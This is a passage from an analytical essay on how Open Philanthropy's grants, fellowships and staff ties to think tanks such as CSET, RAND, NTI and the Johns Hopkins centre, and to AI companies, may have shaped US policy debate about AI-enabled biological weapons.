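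That would be expected if the money influenced NTI's choice of subject, but there are other explanations. Donors write these descriptions and tend to describe a grantee's work in their own terms. The COVID-19 pandemic also began in the middle of the period, which gave every biosecurity group a reason to think about worse pandemics. Open Philanthropy gave NTI $500,000 in May 2020 for its COVID-19 response, which included an online tool for local officials.

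AI does not appear in the stated reasons for either organization's 2017 grant, or in the short description of NTI's 2023 grant. In the biosecurity team's 2026 invitation to applicants, Coefficient Giving said that it expected unprecedented progress in AI and biotechnology, and that AI could make it easier for people to pursue new biological weapons. Applicants that spring could read the donor's views on AI and biology, while applicants in 2017 would have had much less information about them. If grant-seeking has pushed biosecurity researchers towards the AI-bio threat account, the effect should be stronger in recent applications than in those from the programme's first years.

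### CSET and the fear of early regulation

CSET's launch grant supported a new centre that would first study AI and security, brief policymakers, and train people for government posts. The grant had little to do with biology. In Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University*, staff argued that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not by itself prevent accidents or arms races. Staff expected AI to bring more demands for government action, and wanted officials to have good advice when it did.

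The staff took their view of superiority from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. They disclosed in a footnote that Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report. Open Philanthropy was justifying its largest commitment to an AI policy group partly with an argument it had already helped publicize.

The staff also listed premature regulation of AI as a risk of the grant. They worried that CSET might cause it by drawing attention to the technology, but trusted the centre to share their caution. This counts against the view that Open Philanthropy founded CSET to obtain restrictions on AI. In 2019 it was worried about too much regulation as well as too little, though its views may have changed by 2023, when Congress was discussing licences.

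The biosecurity programme funded CSET later, with $3.33 million for a project investigating how much dual-use research is going on in the biosciences and how dangerous it is. That was about 3 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, so most of the centre's funding gave it no special reason to write about biological weapons.

### Gifts at the discretion of RAND's president

Open Philanthropy made gifts to RAND to be spent at Matheny's discretion, and he allocated the money afterward. With an ordinary grant, by contrast, the donor and the grantee agree on a purpose beforehand, even if it is as broad as general support.

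Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* dates the first of these gifts to April 2023. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny used the $5.5 million to start a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on questions policymakers needed answered. He put the $14 million into policy and technical research on biosecurity and training people for the field. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records another $10.5 million on the same terms in October 2023.

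Formally, this gives a donor less control than an ordinary grant. But Open Philanthropy had some idea of where the money would go, because each gift came from one of its programmes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led its biosecurity work, recommended the $14 million, and he is unlikely to have done so without good reason to expect that Matheny would spend it on biosecurity. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the first AI gift and, according to Open Philanthropy, a further $2.5 million in 2024. Trevor Levin of the same team recommended the $6 million recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*.

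Open Philanthropy also knew Matheny, CSET's founding director, well. In 2019 its staff wrote that he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. They considered him so important to CSET that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. According to Good Ventures, he was still in charge at the time of the January 2021 grant. Dewey Murdick had replaced him by the time CSET announced its extra $42 million later that year. Open Philanthropy evidently did reconsider, or at least decided that CSET was worth supporting without him.

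When Matheny later became head of RAND, Open Philanthropy supported his work there and cited his record as one of its reasons. This looks like selection applied to one person. A donor that trusts someone's judgement to resemble its own doesn't need to give him instructions, so the money could have shaped RAND's programme even if it gave none. The support also doesn't show that Matheny chose biosecurity to please the donor, because both may have thought it important for years.

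The later AI gifts seem to have had little to do with biological weapons. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* lists the uses of the May 2025 gift as technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China, and the research fund. The research fund and the Technology and Security Policy Center could each have paid for some work on AI and biology. Because the money is so flexible, an outsider can seldom tell which gift paid for a given report unless RAND says so.

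### Smaller recipients in both fields

CSET and RAND are the two large organizations that both programmes have funded. Both have also funded SecureBio, a smaller non-profit that develops technology and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics. Its biosecurity funding includes $4 million over three years for general support, $3.43 million for an observatory that uses genetic sequencing to look for new pathogens, and $1.42 million over three years for research on the risks of advanced biotechnology. Open Philanthropy also described a $340,000 early-warning project, apparently the same one it later listed at $570,000.

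The AI programme has given SecureBio very little by comparison. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* lists $37,000 for a study of how a team of experts performs on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's benchmark of practical knowledge about viruses. SecureBio wanted to compare AI models with a team as well as with virologists working alone. Another $18,550 went towards an online dashboard of leading models' results on biology tests. Together, the two grants are less than 1 per cent of the roughly $9.5 million listed for SecureBio. They may still have affected the debate about AI more than the sequencing did, because a benchmark score is easy to quote to an official.

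Other groups have money from only one programme but work close to the boundary between the two fields. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, received $410,000 in March 2020 to recruit fellows and hold workshops on preventing the development of biological weapons. Longterm Wiki's *Council on Strategic Risks* reproduces the donor's note on that grant. A later grant of $6.53 million covered fellowships, policy work and running costs. Global Shield, which campaigns for governments to prepare for global catastrophes, received $2.32 million. Open Philanthropy labelled that grant as AI work but also listed it among its biosecurity grants, which suggests that its staff did not always separate the two fields.

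One page of that list, mostly covering 2023 to 2025, gives a rough idea of how the biosecurity money divides between policy and science. It has 25 grants worth about $34.4 million. The Council on Strategic Risks, Global Shield, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received a combined $18.7 million, or 54 per cent. SecureBio received another $8 million. The rest includes grants for antiviral drugs and for a study of ultraviolet light that may disinfect air. A single page is a poor sample of a whole programme, but this one offers some support both to critics who treat policy as a main purpose of the programme and to defenders who object when people describe all of it as lobbying.

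### Allied donors

A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes a think tank less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but it also raises the share of the budget that comes from people worried about global catastrophes. The grant should ease concerns about one donor's power, but not the concern that people with a single outlook fund the whole field.

The allied donors differ in how likely they are to judge grants independently of Open Philanthropy. Longview Philanthropy advises other people on their giving, so money that passes through it may come from donors who have no contact with Open Philanthropy. Sentinel Bio funds only biosecurity, so it has no AI programme to promote, though its staff may see AI as a reason to give.

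The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave to both fields in 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. Groups that lost grants would have needed replacement money quickly, and few donors other than Open Philanthropy were interested in the same work. The collapse therefore probably made the field more dependent on its largest donor just before the debate about AI and biological weapons reached Congress.

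The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, began funding biosecurity only in 2026, so its money could not have affected the 2023 executive order. Its funding creates a different conflict of interest from Good Ventures', because the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, whose models are among those that people fear will help to make weapons. A biosecurity group it funds might hesitate to call OpenAI's models dangerous. The group might also be tempted to exaggerate the danger if OpenAI wanted rules that its competitors would struggle to meet.

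### How much of each budget

According to Open Philanthropy's 2017 figures, its $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins centre came to about $5.3 million a year. The centre's expected annual budget was about $8 million, so the donor would have supplied an estimated two-thirds of its income.

The grant was twice the budget increase because about half of it replaced other money. Roughly $1.5 million a year would free staff from projects they thought less important. Another $1.3 million would partly replace funding from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which had supported the centre before it moved to Johns Hopkins. The remainder would pay for projects and new employees, including a communications director. On these figures, the centre's income from other sources would have fallen from $5.3 million to about $2.7 million.

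Open Philanthropy's staff thought this would make the centre more independent. The centre had relied heavily on government grants and contracts, and they expected it to make more candid recommendations to the government if it took less government money. This seems reasonable, because a think tank that depends on federal contracts has good reason to avoid criticizing federal agencies, and with a private donor it can criticize them more freely. But it then has a reason to avoid criticizing the donor, and the same page shows that Open Philanthropy planned to advise the centre on its priorities.

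By 2023 the main grant was down to about $3.3 million a year. The centre also had money for students, including $3.9 million from Open Philanthropy for its doctoral programme. Without a total budget for those years, it is impossible to say whether the centre's dependence had fallen or it had found other donors to fill the gap.

CSET is the clearest case, and the amounts fit Politico's description of its dependence. Its grants total about $105 million, or $15 million a year over 2019 to 2025. In 2021 the centre had a little over 50 full-time staff, so that average came to nearly $300,000 per full-time employee, which is probably enough to run the whole organization. CSET also thanked Georgetown, the Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network for their support.

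Murdick, by then CSET's director, argued that the form of the funding protected its researchers, who could choose the most important subjects because they did not owe anyone short-term results. A researcher with five years of guaranteed funding does risk less from one unwelcome report than a researcher who has to reapply every year, but that risk grows as the grant nears its end. CSET was funded through 2025, so any pressure its staff felt to please the donor was probably strongest in the last year or two before then.

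NTI also works on nuclear issues, and Open Philanthropy is unlikely to be the main funder of that work. But in 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff expected few others to give NTI's biosecurity programme general support, though they thought it would attract money for particular projects. Open Philanthropy was giving the programme $2 million a year, about $700,000 of which went on the programme's staff. NTI as a whole could probably have survived losing the grant more easily than the biosecurity programme could.

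RAND as a whole depends least on Open Philanthropy, since the federal government provides more than half of its money. The dependence is probably concentrated in the parts that the gifts created or enlarged, such as the training programme and the research fund. Analysts in those parts might worry about the donor even if colleagues who study army logistics do not.

Open Philanthropy has also paid salaries indirectly. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the Horizon Institute's first fellows, some of whom went to RAND and CSET. Those two organizations' own grants do not include this money, so the table somewhat understates their exposure to the donor.

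### Timing, and the limits of a grant page

Johns Hopkins, NTI and RAND all received large awards in 2023, the year of the executive order. NTI's award was at least partly routine, though the shared timing could look like a campaign. Its main grants ran for three years and came in 2017, 2020 and 2023, regardless of what was happening in AI. The 2023 award to Johns Hopkins was its third large one, after those in 2017 and 2019.

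RAND's grant record is the exception. RAND had received little from Open Philanthropy before 2023, then received $30 million within a few months. If a grant caused any of these organizations to take up AI and biological weapons in time to affect the order, RAND is the most likely one. But Open Philanthropy gave the money because it already trusted RAND's new president, Matheny, who could have changed RAND's priorities without it. Telling whether the grants made the difference would require knowing what Matheny planned for RAND before April 2023, which Open Philanthropy did not publish.

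The later grant pages are also less informative. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2017 grant to Johns Hopkins had a budget, a list of reservations and an account of whom the staff had spoken to. The staff also acknowledged that they had not reviewed the centre's publications exhaustively. The note on the $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which was only slightly smaller, was two short paragraphs with no reservations. Grantees reviewed many of the pages before publication, including staff at Johns Hopkins, NTI and CSET for their large early grants, so any disagreement with the donor was unlikely to appear there.

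None of these pages can show whether a researcher changed a conclusion. To find out, one would have to compare the researcher's reports with their earlier work or ask colleagues who have left.

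## Careers, fellowships and ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy did not publish Jason Matheny's plans for RAND, but his career gives some idea of them. He had worked on both biosecurity and AI before he ran anything Open Philanthropy funded. *Jason Matheny*, CSET's official biography, lists a public health degree from Johns Hopkins and jobs at Oxford University and the Center for Biosecurity, as the Johns Hopkins centre was formerly called. He later directed IARPA, which funds advanced research for US intelligence agencies. In 2016 he co-led the White House's plan for AI research, and he served on White House committees on AI and on biosecurity.

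Jason Matheny became CSET's founding director in 2019 and held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which accompanied his testimony to a House committee, dates his start at RAND to July 2022. Open Philanthropy made its first discretionary gift to him there nine months later. He also sat on the Horizon Institute's advisory board at some point. In September 2023 he joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

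This history suggests much more strongly that Open Philanthropy backed Matheny for interests he already had than that its money shaped them. He had spent his working life in both AI and biology. The money did expand what he could do, since Open Philanthropy gave him a new institution to run and then millions to spend at another. Some of his staff moved with him, including Jeff Alstott, an information scientist who had worked with him in two White House offices and joined RAND in 2022.

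### Between the grantmaker and its grantees

NTI hired Jaime Yassif from Open Philanthropy in 2018. In 2022 Shayna Korol joined NTI's biological programme on a fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded. Yassif, Korol and one other colleague wrote NTI's 2023 paper on catastrophic biological risks. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy asked for the paper or saw a draft. Still, the paper's view was not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy, because two of its three authors had come to NTI through the donor.

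Helen Toner was an analyst at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET, where she was director of strategy by 2023. Andrew Snyder-Beattie appears in the grant records only as a funder.

Sella Nevo ran RAND's Meselson Center, which studies synthesis screening and the use of AI in biology with partial funding from Open Philanthropy. He also wrote a report with Matheny, Alstott and others on how AI companies should protect their models from theft. In December 2023 he told VentureBeat that such connections should surprise nobody, because effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, and anyone with long experience of the subject had probably met them.

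Nevo is right that a small field will look like a conspiracy to anyone who traces the connections between its members. His argument is less reassuring about how these people came to make up the field, because Open Philanthropy was by then paying many of them.

### The Horizon fellowship

The fellowship that became Horizon began inside Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022 for a first class of 15 technology fellows and filed the grant under both AI and biosecurity. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, described its origin in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months and then helped launch CSET, where he found that people who understood the technology had almost no way into policy jobs. He knew Open Philanthropy as CSET's main funder. Because he had no non-profit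 of his own, Open Philanthropy agreed to host a trial, and Horizon took over after the first round.

Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do short paid work tests, according to a job notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Those accepted get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. Then they look for a host office. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but fellows choose which offices to approach and the offices choose whom to take. Opportunity Desk (2026), which advertised the 2027 class, says nearly 100 per cent of fellows are matched with a host. Horizon pays the salary for a year or two, and the host directs the work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000.

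Under this design, a donor cannot send a particular fellow to a particular senator, but could still affect who gets into the programme. The evidence on that conflicts. Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, both said that nobody screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. But *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quoted an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later page on the programme left out the sentence about shared interests.

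The first class looks fairly mixed. Three of Open Philanthropy's 15 biographies mention earlier work at an institute devoted to extreme or long-term risks: Di Cooke at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jassi Pannu at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Hadrien Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness. Krystal Jackson had been an organizer with Data for Black Lives. In September 2023, that group and others briefed Congress on the civil rights problems of existing AI, as a counterweight to the donors' network. The biographies list past employers, not opinions, so more than three fellows may have shared the donor's concerns. Even so, sharing those concerns was probably not a requirement for selection.

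Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Of the five who specialized in biosecurity, two went to the Johns Hopkins centre and one to NTI, both of which Open Philanthropy already supported. The other two joined the Defense Department and the health department.

Zwetsloot said that the plan was always for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed a few others, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Horizon was slow to diversify its funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about 99 per cent of the gifts it lists for that year. It lists roughly $30 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Nearly half of that came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic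 Trust, which manage accounts for other donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money it was, and some of it may also have come from the couple.

### Which Senate offices had fellows in 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, worked on AI legislation in 2023 mainly with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for advanced AI, and the staff of the Commerce Committee. Politico asked each office what its fellow did.

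| Office | Fellow's field | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | Works under senior aides; the senator decides policy |
| Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | "Limited involvement" in AI; busy with a biotechnology commission |
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI, previously at OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
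| Commerce Committee | AI | Mostly the CHIPS and Science Act; since hired as permanent staff |

Of the five offices, only Young's had a biosecurity fellow, so it is the most relevant to the account of the AI-bio threat. His spokesperson's answer suggests that the fellow did little to connect AI and biosecurity, although the biotechnology commission on which Young served might have discussed AI as well. The fellows in Heinrich's and Rounds's offices attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September. Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members.

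A later placement covered both AI and biology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Horizon's profile of a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports. He studied whether export controls could "mitigate converged AI and bio risks". By then, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

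Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable profile for potential donors, says that everyone who had finished the fellowship remained in policy or public service. At TechCongress, an older programme that has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, two-thirds have remained in public service or non-profits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). If both figures are accurate, a Horizon grant buys influence that outlasts the one- or two-year fellowship, though the kind of influence depends on what the former fellows believe.

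### Biosecurity fellowships

Two of the organizations that Open Philanthropy funds run biosecurity fellowships. The Johns Hopkins centre runs Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, and the Council on Strategic Risks runs a programme that Open Philanthropy supported in May 2023 and again in 2024, when it gave $141,222. Neither fellowship depends on a vacancy in government, and a fellow can hold several such posts at once.

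In 2022 Jassi Pannu was a Horizon fellow at the Johns Hopkins centre, a member of its Emerging Leaders class and a fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, while training as a physician at Stanford. She had earlier worked at Google AI and advised the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Someone with this background could have linked AI and biological risk without prompting, and it would be hard to attribute that link to any one of her fellowships.

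An official who saw the names of all three institutions might also have mistaken one expert for three. Joint events have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Horizon and Brown University's Pandemic Center, which received $450,000 from Open Philanthropy, jointly ran a weekend in Washington for people considering careers in biosecurity policy.

### Borrowed staff and the Buchanan documents

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies temporarily borrow people from universities, non-profits and other governments. The borrowed person usually stays on the home institution's payroll, and the agency may repay the institution. Politico and the Washington Examiner have written that the Act also lets non-profits pay fellows in Congress. That description may be too broad, since the Act is mainly about assignments to agencies and Congress has its own ethics rules for fellows.

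In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while at the White House, used the personnel law to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with the administration's AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

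The reimbursement weakens the newspaper's case, because taxpayers covered Buchanan's salary, whereas donors pay a Horizon fellow's salary for the whole placement. The appointment is still evidence of a network, since CSET's former director hired one of the center's senior people into government when Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's money.

The article cites limits on selling advanced computer chips to China as a link between the appointment and Anthropic. Buchanan helped design the limits, and in 2025 Anthropic urged President Trump's administration to keep such controls. But Anthropic's support years later does not show that it helped shape them, and many people with no link to the company wanted to keep the chips from China's military. The newspaper acknowledged that CSET's donors had not necessarily dictated anyone's opinions.

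Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. His reply answers the accusation of divided loyalty well, but it does not really address the complaint that one donor's think tank had unusually good access. The documents, which cover a single appointment, do not address that complaint either. The published account of them contains nothing about biological weapons.

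### OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit. Levine said the grant was for AI safety work and bought no shares, and Forbes India reports that neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016.

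Moskovitz acquired shares in Anthropic when he took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021, and in October 2023 he promised to put any returns into philanthropy. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, which Tuna said was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". By November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, a little over 2 per cent of the roughly $21 billion that Forbes India attributed to Moskovitz and Good Ventures, so protecting it seems unlikely to explain a decade of grants.

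The transfer came too late to affect the 2023 debate, when Moskovitz still held the shares himself. A smaller conflict of interest also remains, because the couple will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Luke Muehlhauser's position seems more awkward than Moskovitz's investment. He ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, and in October 2023 he was also one of Anthropic's four directors. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, but a director owes a company loyalty whether or not he owns shares. He was therefore responsible both for an AI company's interests and for choosing which think tanks got money to advise on regulating such companies. He had left the board by the time Anthropic published the list of directors that appears in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique of the company's governance.

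Matheny was one of the first five trustees of the trust discussed in that critique. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms, and can elect and remove some of its directors. Within four years, they were to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and Muehlhauser may have helped choose them. Kanika Bahl, another of the five, ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that has received $206 million from Moskovitz and Tuna.

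RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts of interest. He gave up the seat in December 2023, and Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt any conflict with RAND's policy work. He still held the seat in October, when Biden signed an order that RAND had advised on. Anthropic has since announced the departures of three other original trustees.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. He was still Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy in 2023, and he joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. A spouse's shares are a financial interest by any ordinary standard, so accepting Levine's statement that money did not motivate the donors, their staff or their grantees requires more trust in Karnofsky's case than in Muehlhauser's.

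### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not draft laws that might benefit their funder or work on subjects in which it has a policy interest. In his view, the Horizon fellowship amounted to the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that using Horizon disguised the source of the money. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paid for foreign policy fellows through a foundation that looked independent.

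Zwetsloot answered that Horizon takes no policy positions. Under its rules, it cannot accept money from anyone who appears to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship. He and Levine pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also fund technology fellows. Zwetsloot said of fellows from AI companies that some former employees are quite critical of the companies they left.

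Stretton's wording goes too far, because Open Philanthropy is not the AI industry and people with effective altruist ties have not always done what AI companies wanted. VentureBeat noted that the outside directors who dismissed Altman from OpenAI in November 2023, including Toner, all had such ties.

Skaggs's comparison is harder to answer, because AIPAC's interest is in policy, not profit. Horizon's rule covers a donor who wants a certain bill, but it does not clearly cover one who wants more people in government to worry about catastrophes and leaves the details to them. That is closer to what Open Philanthropy said it wanted from its early biosecurity training. Skaggs asked for full disclosure of who pays, which would be a simple remedy. The office could print the original donor's name next to the fellow's, and colleagues could decide whether to discount the fellow's advice.

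Stretton's remedy would have greater drawbacks. If fellows were barred from working on every subject that interested their funder, few foundations would pay for them, and Congress has little to replace them with. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, reported that as late as October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. Without fellows, offices would rely more on company briefings. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts lobbying spending for the previous year, on all subjects, at $26 million for Meta and $16.5 million for Google. By comparison, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit.

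### What passed through the channel

Career histories show that Open Philanthropy and its grantees had contacts in government, but they seldom show what anyone discussed. Blumenthal's office would not discuss its fellow's work on licensing. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

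An email from Alstott is a rare exception. On 19 April 2023 he sent members of the Omidyar Network, a group founded by another technology billionaire, a detailed plan for licensing AI to "constrain the proliferation" of the most advanced systems. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told them it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said he made that request because the plan was not yet final.

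Open Philanthropy made its first discretionary gift to RAND that month. The plan was already detailed and widely shared, so Alstott had probably formed his view before the money arrived, though he may have known it was coming. The email confirms that RAND's staff used their contacts in Congress to argue for a policy that worried critics of the donors, but not that any of the 40 changed their minds.

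Similar evidence about the fellows is unlikely to come out soon. The Buchanan documents became public because freedom-of-information law covers much of the executive branch, but that law does not apply to Congress, so a senator can keep a fellow's memos private indefinitely.

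## Meetings and reports that set out a common threat

Think tanks publish their reports, and some also publish their meetings' attendance lists, whereas Congress can keep a fellow's memos private. Between 2022 and 2026, the reports came to present much the same four ideas: language models lower the skill an attacker needs, biological design tools increase the harm the worst attack could do, DNA companies should screen their orders, and AI developers should test models before releasing them.

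### Where the ideas came from

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, by the Oxford researcher Sandbrink (2023), is probably the clearest early statement of all four ideas. Open Philanthropy funded his doctoral research.

Sandbrink thought chatbots and design tools posed different dangers. With a search engine, a beginner has to find and understand the right documents. A chatbot can combine many sources, explain them at the reader's level and mention things the reader did not know to ask about. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. One theory is that its lead scientist failed partly because he misunderstood a basic point about the agent, which a chatbot could have explained. Sandbrink was less sure how much chatbots would help with practical skills. An AI assistant might pass on laboratory tricks that people seldom write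 down, but it would do little for someone who is clumsy with a pipette.

Sandbrink introduced the term "biological design tools" and expected these tools to help experts more than beginners. Some biologists think evolution forces a trade-off in natural pathogens between how easily they spread and how much harm they do, and he feared that someone using the tools to design a pathogen might avoid it. He also thought more predictable weapons could tempt governments, some of which had built biological weapons but found them too unreliable to use. The two dangers would combine if chatbots let many people use tools that only experts can handle now.

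His remedies included independent tests before release and mandatory screening of DNA orders. He described the risks as still largely speculative and called for careful experiments comparing AI with the internet. He revised the paper after Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the later version cites, so some of the paper's wording may date from after June.

Others had already proposed or practised parts of this. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system for finding medicines could design plausible new toxic chemicals. Filippa Lentzos, the critic of Gates and Open Philanthropy, was a co-author. Their paper was about chemicals, which do not spread from person to person, but they raised the concern about design tools a year before Sandbrink did.

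An association of DNA companies published the second version of its voluntary screening protocol in November 2017, years before chatbots became a new reason for screening. NTI was working on a shared screening method by 2019, after its first grant from Open Philanthropy.

AI developers were also testing models before most of the think tanks wrote about such testing. OpenAI tried an early form of it on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued generally for evaluating models for extreme risks. The best-known early illustration of the concern about chatbots came in June, when Emily Soice and colleagues described a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used them to look into pandemic pathogens. Sandbrink pointed out that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet.

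These dates make it hard to argue that Open Philanthropy invented the account, but it did fund Sandbrink, who combined the parts of the account and named one of them. Since Open Philanthropy sought out graduate students who shared its outlook, his funding looks at least as much like selection as influence. Without the funding, he might have written the same paper or worked on something else.

### How the main reports compare

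NTI published its main report on the subject, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), four months after Sandbrink's paper. The report also treated chatbots and design tools separately, and added a third category, automated science, in which AI plans experiments or carries them out with laboratory robots.

They interviewed more than 30 people and named 27 of them. At least six of the 27 had received funding from Open Philanthropy or worked at institutions it has supported: Jason Matheny and Sella Nevo at RAND, Michael Montague at Johns Hopkins, Kevin Esvelt at MIT, Tessa Alexanian at the Council on Strategic Risks, and Sandbrink. Four worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, and most of the others were scientists at universities, public laboratories and biotechnology companies. People with a known link to Open Philanthropy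 were a minority, though they may have had more to say about policy than the protein designers did.

According to Carter and colleagues, the experts interviewed broadly agreed that AI would let a wider range of people engineer biology, and so would probably bring some risk. An attacker would still need money, equipment, materials and practical skill. The experts disagreed about how large the risk was and which tools contributed most to it.

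The authors had closer ties to the donor than most of their interviewees did. According to her biography in the report, the roughly $40 million in grants that Jaime Yassif recommended at Open Philanthropy "rebuilt the field". Sabrina Chwalek had been a research assistant at the Horizon Institute, and Christopher Isaac had taken part in the Johns Hopkins centre's biosecurity fellowship. Sarah Carter, the lead author, was a consultant who had worked on biotechnology policy for more than 12 years and had earlier worked at the White House science office. Nicole Wheeler, who studies pathogen genomes at the University of Birmingham, had commented on Sandbrink's paper, and he gave an interview for the report.

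The report thanks Fidelity Charitable, which manages donors' accounts, so the original donor is unknown. At the time, NTI had a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy for work on catastrophic biological risks. That grant may have covered some of the staff's time even if it did not pay for the report.

In December 2023, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security followed with *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio*, a summary of a meeting it had held. Its subject is narrower than that of NTI's report, and its demands are stronger. The centre's staff concentrated on general-purpose AI models and on pathogens that could start a pandemic. They wanted the government to block the release of highly capable models until evaluators had tested them for pandemic risks and developers had dealt with the findings. They also wanted Congress to make developers liable if they fell below a legal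 standard of care. They said much less about screening, and left the regulation of "biological service providers", which would presumably include DNA companies, to further research.

The staff accepted that nobody yet knew how much AI would lower the barriers to making a weapon. They cited five works as evidence that models could help scientists with biological experiments. Two were technical: a Microsoft study of GPT-4 and a paper on a chemistry assistant that Sandbrink had also cited. The others were NTI's report, a report by Sophie Rose and Cassidy Nelson for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and a working paper by Richard Moulange and colleagues on governing design tools. Because the Johns Hopkins summary rested partly on NTI's report, an official who read it after that report might have mistaken it for an independent finding.

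Other funded institutions have emphasized different points. In early 2026, Transformer reported that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had found no relation between a design tool's potential danger and whether its developers had released it openly. Moulange, who works at the British centre, expected that within a few years people would ask AI agents biological questions and the agents would run the specialized tools for them. Steph Batalis of CSET was not sure that lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. She noted that fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks have ever occurred, too few to settle the question. She thought closing basic gaps in biosecurity would do more good than measures aimed at AI.

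| Work | Ideas adopted | What the authors relied on | Money | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbrink, June 2023 | All four | Past weapons programmes and early studies of chatbots | Open Philanthropy funded his doctorate | Treats the risks as largely speculative |
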